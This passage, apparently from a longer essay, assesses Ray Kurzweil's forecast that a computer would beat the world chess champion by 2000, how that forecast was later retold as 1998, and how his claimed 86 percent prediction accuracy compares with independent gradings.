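Kramnik led the 2002 match after four games but blundered a piece in game five and lost game six after a speculative sacrifice. He had been able to practice against the program beforehand, and the Mail & Guardian reported criticism that the rules heavily favored him. A draw under conditions that favored Kramnik suggests that the machine was already at least close to his level.

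Strategies designed to beat computers still worked in 2003. *Kasparov draws vs. X3D Fritz* (2003) describes how Kasparov decisively beat the program in the third game by building a row of pawns that it could not break through. ChessBase's *Man vs Machine* (October 2003) presented the statistician Jeff Sonas's view that computers would not inevitably overtake the best humans.

The balance shifted within the next three years. Hydra, a machine with special-purpose chess hardware, lost no games to Adams, whom IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* described as the world's seventh-ranked player. Kramnik had just reunited the two championship titles when he lost to Deep Fritz in 2006, so this time the machine beat an undisputed champion. He overlooked an immediate checkmate in one game, so the score was worse than his overall play. But no champion has played a serious match on level terms against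 a leading program since. Kramnik thought that by around 2010 a human had no chance at all.

On this reading, Kurzweil's date of 2000 was six to ten years too early. It might have been closer if IBM had continued the project. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) estimated that a redesigned chip, which nobody built, could search 30 million positions a second and might allow a desktop computer to beat the champion.

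### Kurzweil's forecast for personal computers

Kurzweil wrote an essay explaining why Deep Fritz only drew in 2002, five years after Deep Blue's win. *Ray Kurzweil is incompetent for computer chess* (Tueschen, 2003), a hostile post on a computer chess forum, quotes long passages from it. Deep Fritz ran on eight ordinary processors and searched about 2.5 million positions a second, a little over one percent of Deep Blue's speed. Kurzweil thought it played about as well as Deep Blue because it was better at deciding which lines to ignore, which he considered a form of pattern recognition.

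This was a change of emphasis from 1990, because he was now crediting better judgment with making up for a shallower search.

Kurzweil predicted that a program like Deep Fritz would reach 200 million positions a second in six years. ChessBase's *¿Humanos más listos y ordenadores más tontos?* (2003) quotes his conclusion that such programs, running on personal computers, would routinely beat humans by the end of the decade, and that people would then really lose interest in chess.

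The speed forecast assumed that computers would double in speed every year. At the 18-month doubling in Kurzweil's 1990 book, the same 80-fold increase takes nine and a half years. Even that was probably optimistic for a home computer. The Coding Horror blog's *Chess* reported about 4.45 million positions a second on a new PC with Intel's Core 2 Duo chip, which went on sale in 2006. If speed had doubled every year after that, a home computer would not have reached 200 million positions a second until about 2012.

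His forecast about playing strength came true anyway. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that a $50 program for a home PC would crush most grandmasters. Programmers had improved the software so much that it no longer needed Deep Blue's speed. But Kurzweil was wrong about people losing interest. In February 2003, a New York Times article reproduced in Wold (2003), *A nice article. Take two*, described how players used computers to prepare for games against each other.

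### Which forecasters were right

Levy's 1997 article, *Crystal Balls*, also examined which forecasters had come closest. Forecasts based on trend lines were close to the actual date of May 1997. Berliner's 1998 was a year late, and Levy's own 1994 was three years early. Kurzweil's "by 2000" was correct as a deadline, though about three years late if read as a specific date. Experts' guesses were more scattered. In the 1989 survey, Hsu's guess of 1994 was three years early, while Levy's guess of 2014 was seventeen years late.

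Hyatt had moved his estimate to 2010–2020 four years before the match. He expected Kasparov to survive the machine's tactics and then exploit its general-purpose chess knowledge, such as a rule that rewarded a rook on the seventh rank even when the rook was needed elsewhere. He was right to doubt that Deep Blue would search all lines to 14 plies, since it averaged 12.2, but he underestimated how much chess knowledge the team could put on a chip. His forecast was wrong because he had been asked about a match, though his range would have been a good estimate of when humans no longer had any chance.

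The computer scientist Alejandro López-Ortiz had predicted that Kasparov would not lose before 2000, provided he could study the machine's games against other grandmasters. After the match, López-Ortiz named two mistakes in his reasoning. He had believed that grandmasters rarely made simple errors, but computer analysis was finding many of them, and he hadn't considered how much harder the designers would work as they got close to their goal. However, Kasparov could not study such games in 1997, and López-Ortiz later took the Deep Fritz draw as support for his original view.

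Another participant in the 1993 discussion guessed that a computer would beat the champion in a single game in 1996 and in a match in 2020. He got the first date right, but the match win came in 1997, only fifteen months after the game win.

### Did machines keep gaining 45 points a year?

HiTech was rated 2405 in July 1988. A gain of 45 points a year from there gives about 2800 in May 1997, almost exactly Kasparov's rating. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because HiTech's rating was on the American scale. If we subtract Levy's 150 points, the machines must have gained about 60 points a year to reach 2800. IBM's hundreds of custom chips probably contributed to the faster pace.

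Progress then slowed at the top. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) put the gain since Kasparov's defeat at about 450 points in 18 years, or 25 a year. At 45 a year, the gain would have been 810. Each doubling of computer speed also added fewer points. The old rule of 200 points per ply implies about 77 points per doubling at a branching factor of six. By the early 2000s the usual estimate was 50, and by 2014 it was closer to 30. The best programs on the main engine lists of the mid-2020s are rated roughly 3600, a gain of a little under 30 points a year since Deep Blue.

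Programs on ordinary computers improved more steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which tests programs against each other, rose roughly linearly from 1984 to 2018. These programs started far below Deep Blue. The largest jump, in 2008, came partly from a change of test computer, which coincided with the arrival of a much stronger program.

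These numbers cannot be compared directly with human ratings, because engines now play almost entirely against other engines. Tueschen raised the same objection to Kurzweil's essay, in which Kurzweil took the flat ratings of the top players, just under 2800, as proof that humans had made no progress. If all the leading players improve together, their ratings do not rise. Regan lists Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in May 2014, as the highest human rating and places the engines far above 3000. The gap is certainly large, but nobody has measured it in games between people and machines.

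## How the prediction is counted in Kurzweil's record

After Deep Blue's win, the chess forecast became a standard example of Kurzweil's foresight. People who cite it usually give the date as 1998 instead of 2000 and leave out Berliner. Some also mention that 86 percent of Kurzweil's predictions came true, a figure that doesn't cover the chess forecast.

### How 2000 became 1998

Kurzweil dropped Berliner's name first, in his 1992 column. The year 2000 still appears in the 1996 web copy of his timeline.

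By March 1999, almost two years after the match, the date had become 1998. Kurzweil was then promoting his next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *'Human' machines*, an admiring profile in The Christian Science Monitor, credited the 1990 book with predicting the champion's defeat "by the year 1998". Three months later, in *Artificial Intelligence?*, Gulker (1999) wrote in The Independent that Kurzweil had predicted in 1988 that a computer would beat a grandmaster in 1998. That forecast would have been ten years too late, since HiTech beat the grandmaster Denker in 1988. Both writers were discussing the new book, so they probably took the date from the book, its publicity or Kurzweil himself.

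Kurzweil certainly used it himself the next year, in a talk that Partisan Review printed in its *Information Technology Symposium* (2000). He said he had calculated that a computer would take the title in 1998, based on how many moves ahead a champion must see and the speed of special-purpose computers. He called this "overly conservative by one year." The method he described, his look-ahead calculation, gave 1998 only as the early end of a range that ran to 2043.

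A decade later, Kurzweil gave the same date in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), a long review of his own forecasts. He listed the champion's defeat "by 1998" among the accurate predictions of the 1990 book and wrote that Deep Blue had won a year ahead of his prediction. In the introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he gave the newer examples of Go and the quiz show Jeopardy!, which he said AI had mastered sooner than experts expected.

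Other people have repeated the 1998 version. Boys Who Cried AI's *Ray Kurzweil*, an entry on a website about AI predictions, puts it in quotation marks as Kurzweil's own words. Some sources keep the original date. The software engineer Dan Luu dated the forecast "by 2000" in *futurist predictions* (2022). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives the same date, but says only that Kurzweil predicted a computer would beat "a human" at chess, which a program first did in 1956 according to his own timeline.

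The change makes the forecast look more precise than it was, because Kurzweil's own guess had been 2000. In his defense, Deep Blue met both dates, and he had always expected the true date to fall near the early end of his range. A speaker who mentions an old forecast in one sentence also can't be expected to explain the source of every number.

### What the 86 percent covers

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil described what life would be like in 2009. In the 2010 essay, he divided that description into 147 predictions and graded them. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", a total of 127, or 86 percent. He judged 17 partially correct and three wrong.

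The chess forecast isn't among the graded predictions, because Deep Blue had already won when the book came out. Kurzweil mentioned the match once in the grading, as evidence for his prediction of renewed interest in the Turing test. He marked that prediction correct and wrote that Deep Blue's victory had helped people accept the idea of a thinking machine. The essay also has a section on the 1990 book, but he only quoted passages from it without grading them, and none is about chess.

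Kurzweil used "essentially correct" for a prediction that was likely to come true within a year or two. He argued that he had made his predictions by decade, and that his critics had expected them to come true many decades later or never. His example was a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. He wrote that if one passed in 2033, Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil's vision of the future would still be essentially correct.

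That is a reasonable way to judge a general vision of the future, but it fits poorly with Kurzweil's claims in the same essay that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong and that he started forecasting to get the timing right. The chess forecast doesn't need this leniency, since the match came before either date.

His percentage also depends on how he divides a book into predictions. In a January 2010 reply to the blogger Michael Anissimov, he had counted only 108 predictions in the same book and judged 102 of them (94 percent) correct or essentially correct. John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, reported this earlier count in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010).

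Later writers have applied the 86 percent to more predictions than Kurzweil graded. Luu quotes Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, describing the 147 predictions as those Kurzweil "has made since the 1990's". A reader would naturally take the 86 percent as the score for his whole career.

### Independent gradings

Kurzweil complained that critics picked out his few misses and ignored everything else. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, avoided this problem in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) by having volunteers assess all of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He divided them into 172 statements, which the volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. Of the ratings from nine volunteers, 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the website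 Youtopia, was harsher, with 30 percent true and 57 percent false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment."

These volunteers and Kurzweil graded the same book's predictions for the same year, so much of the gap between 42 and 86 percent must come from how they interpreted them. For example, Kurzweil had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this essentially correct, partly because a processor with several cores could count as several computers.

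Easy predictions can also raise a score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer noted marking the first statement false and the second true. A forecaster can therefore score 50 percent on this pair while being wrong about the only new technology in it.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), he reported that 34 volunteers gave 3,078 ratings of 105 predictions. The results were considerably worse than for 2009, with more than half strongly wrong. Neither exercise included the chess prediction, because all the predictions came from the 1999 book.

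Luu objected to adding up ratings across predictions, since volunteers could skip any they liked. About 12 percent of the ratings for 2019 were "true", but when he averaged the ratings for each prediction, only three of the 105 averages rounded to "true" and 32 to "false". Skipping can't have distorted the total much, because 24 volunteers rated every prediction and supplied about four-fifths of the ratings. Averaging is also a harsh test, since a prediction that eight out of ten people call true and two call false rounds only to "weakly true". But by either method, few of the predictions for 2019 had clearly come true.

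Luu's own grading produced the lowest score. He graded the list of Kurzweil's predictions that Wikipedia had when Diamandis cited it, judging each prediction as written and counting near misses as misses. Four of 59 (7 percent) passed, and a looser count gave seven of 62 (11 percent). The list includes some entries from the 1990 timeline but omits the chess forecast, as Luu noted. Adding it to the strict count would give five of 60, about 8 percent.

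Luu graded alone, using a list that Wikipedia's editors had chosen, and he was very strict. For example, he marked false Kurzweil's prediction that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, because only the book-sized ones had become common. His 7 percent probably understates how often Kurzweil was right, just as the 86 percent overstates it.

Rennie didn't calculate a percentage. He argued that Kurzweil's clearest successes were unoriginal and that many other predictions were worded too loosely to fail. Kurzweil's admirers praised his 1990 prediction of an online society, for instance, but the French were already using almost three million home terminals in 1987 to look up phone numbers and exchange messages. As an example of loose wording, he cited the prediction that displays built into eyeglasses would project images into people's eyes. Kurzweil counted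 it as correct because some existed, and pointed out that he hadn't said they would be common.

Kurzweil had told Anissimov that he welcomed accountability, but that reviews should avoid selection bias and "myopic interpretations" of his words. Rennie found this hard to reconcile with defenses that depended on exact wording. His objection had some merit, since Kurzweil read "computer displays" literally but "computer" very broadly. Kurzweil also objected to Rennie's article, putting much emphasis on the word "foolproof", which an editor had inserted without Rennie's knowledge.

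Rennie didn't discuss chess either. His complaint about loose wording applies less to the chess prediction than to most of Kurzweil's forecasts, because a match result is a public fact. Specialists had been publishing their own predicted dates for years, however, so his complaint about originality applies more strongly.

### The other forecasts in the 1990 timeline

None of these gradings shows how the chess forecast compares with the others Kurzweil made at the same time. The 1990 book's timeline has eight entries dated 2000 or "early 2000s".

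| Forecast | Date given | True by then? | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers several thousand times more powerful than in 1990 | 2000 | No | Long since passed |
| Chips with over a billion components | 2000 | Only as prototypes | Ordinary |
| A computer as world chess champion | 2000 | Yes, if a match win counts | Computers far stronger than people |
| Translating telephones | Early 2000s | No | Available on ordinary phones |
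| Machines that show speech as text for the deaf | Early 2000s | Not reliably | Available on ordinary phones |
| Robotic leg supports that let paraplegics walk and climb stairs | Early 2000s | No | On sale, but not widely used |
| Answering machines that question callers | Early 2000s | No | Available on some phones |
| An automatic driver installed in one's car | Early 2000s | No | Driverless taxis in some cities |

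The chess prediction is the only clear hit, meaning a forecast that came true by its stated date. The prediction of a billion-component chip is debatable. Manufacturers had built experimental memory chips with that many components by the late 1990s, but Intel's Pentium 4 processor of 2000 had about 42 million transistors, and the company's first processor with more than a billion came in 2006.

Translating telephones took much longer. Kurzweil acknowledged that none were on sale in June 2009, though the first phone apps appeared a few months later. Luu thought the technology was basically hopeless in 2010 and its translations were still "comically bad" in 2022. The second judgment is now out of date, because phones can translate a call while people are speaking. The forecast was right about the technology but about twenty years too early.

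The automatic driver was late by a similar margin, and it works differently from the one in the timeline. Kurzweil expected a device that drivers would install in their own cars and that would communicate with other cars and with sensors in the road. Today's driverless taxis belong to company fleets and rely mainly on their own sensors and maps. In the discussion below *Assessing Kurzweil*, one of Kurzweil's defenders cited the chess success, dated 1998, and then called Google's self-driving car an unexpected leap that even Kurzweil probably hadn't seen coming by 2011. Kurzweil had predicted that self-driving cars would arrive several years before 2011, but his defender had apparently never heard of that missed prediction.

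Kurzweil did better with one prediction for 2010, that a personal computer would be able to answer many kinds of questions because it could find the information. Internet search engines had made that true before 2010.

The last entry in the timeline predicts that a computer will pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with the language model GPT-4.5, and picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. On that short version of the test, the forecast came true near the beginning of its range, but Kurzweil's bet with Kapor requires a much harder version. Kurzweil narrowed the 1990 range to 2029 in the 1999 book, and in 2024 he described that forecast as unchanged.

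Some recent assessments are more favourable, partly because some of Kurzweil's predictions about language and speech came true late. Digital Watch's *Most transformative decade begins as Kurzweil’s AI vision unfolds* describes many of his projections for the 2020s as having come true "with unsettling accuracy". Armstrong's volunteers would have been much less positive about his predictions for 2019. A forecast that fails in 2019 and comes true in 2025 can count as a failure or a success, depending on how much the date matters.

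### How much one success can show

A successful forecast is good evidence of skill if people without that skill would probably have got it wrong. The median answer in the 1989 survey of specialists was also about 2000, so roughly half expected a computer to beat the champion by then. Someone who knew nothing about chess computers could have copied the median and had the same success as Kurzweil.

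Under Bayes' rule, this success should change a reader's opinion of Kurzweil only a little. Suppose an exceptionally good forecaster would get such a deadline right 90 percent of the time and an ordinary one 50 percent. A success then multiplies the odds that the forecaster is exceptional by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. A reader who had given Kurzweil a 20 percent chance of being exceptional would raise it to about 31 percent.

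The 1998 version of the forecast looks much more impressive than "by 2000." Suppose an exceptional forecaster would come within a year of the right date half the time, and an ordinary one a tenth of the time. A forecast that close would then multiply the odds that the forecaster is exceptional by five, raising a 20 percent probability to about 56 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why it matters which version is counted. Berliner also matters, because he had published the 1998 date first.

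Kurzweil's Turing test forecast could turn out to be better evidence of his forecasting ability than his chess prediction. By his account, a survey of AI experts in 2018 still put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060, while he had been predicting 2029 for almost twenty years. If a computer passes the strict test by 2029, he will have been right where most specialists were wrong, which was not the case with chess.

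Even an impressive success means less if someone picked it out of a long list afterward. If a forecaster makes 20 independent predictions, each with a 10 percent chance of coming true, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. Luu makes the same point with a forecaster who gets only 4 percent of 500 predictions right. Those 20 successes are enough to build a reputation if nobody counts the 480 failures.

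Kurzweil's 2010 summary of the 1990 book is selective. It names the World Wide Web, the fall of the Soviet Union and the chess match as examples of accurate predictions, but omits the timeline's dates for translating telephones and automatic drivers. His critics can also be selective, as he pointed out, by listing only his failures. Counting every forecast avoids both problems. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes a verdict on each of its predictions. Through its 2026 edition, it had recorded 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses, a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for partial successes. Those forecasts looked only a year ahead, so the rate can't be compared directly with Kurzweil's, but readers can see the misses as well as the hits.
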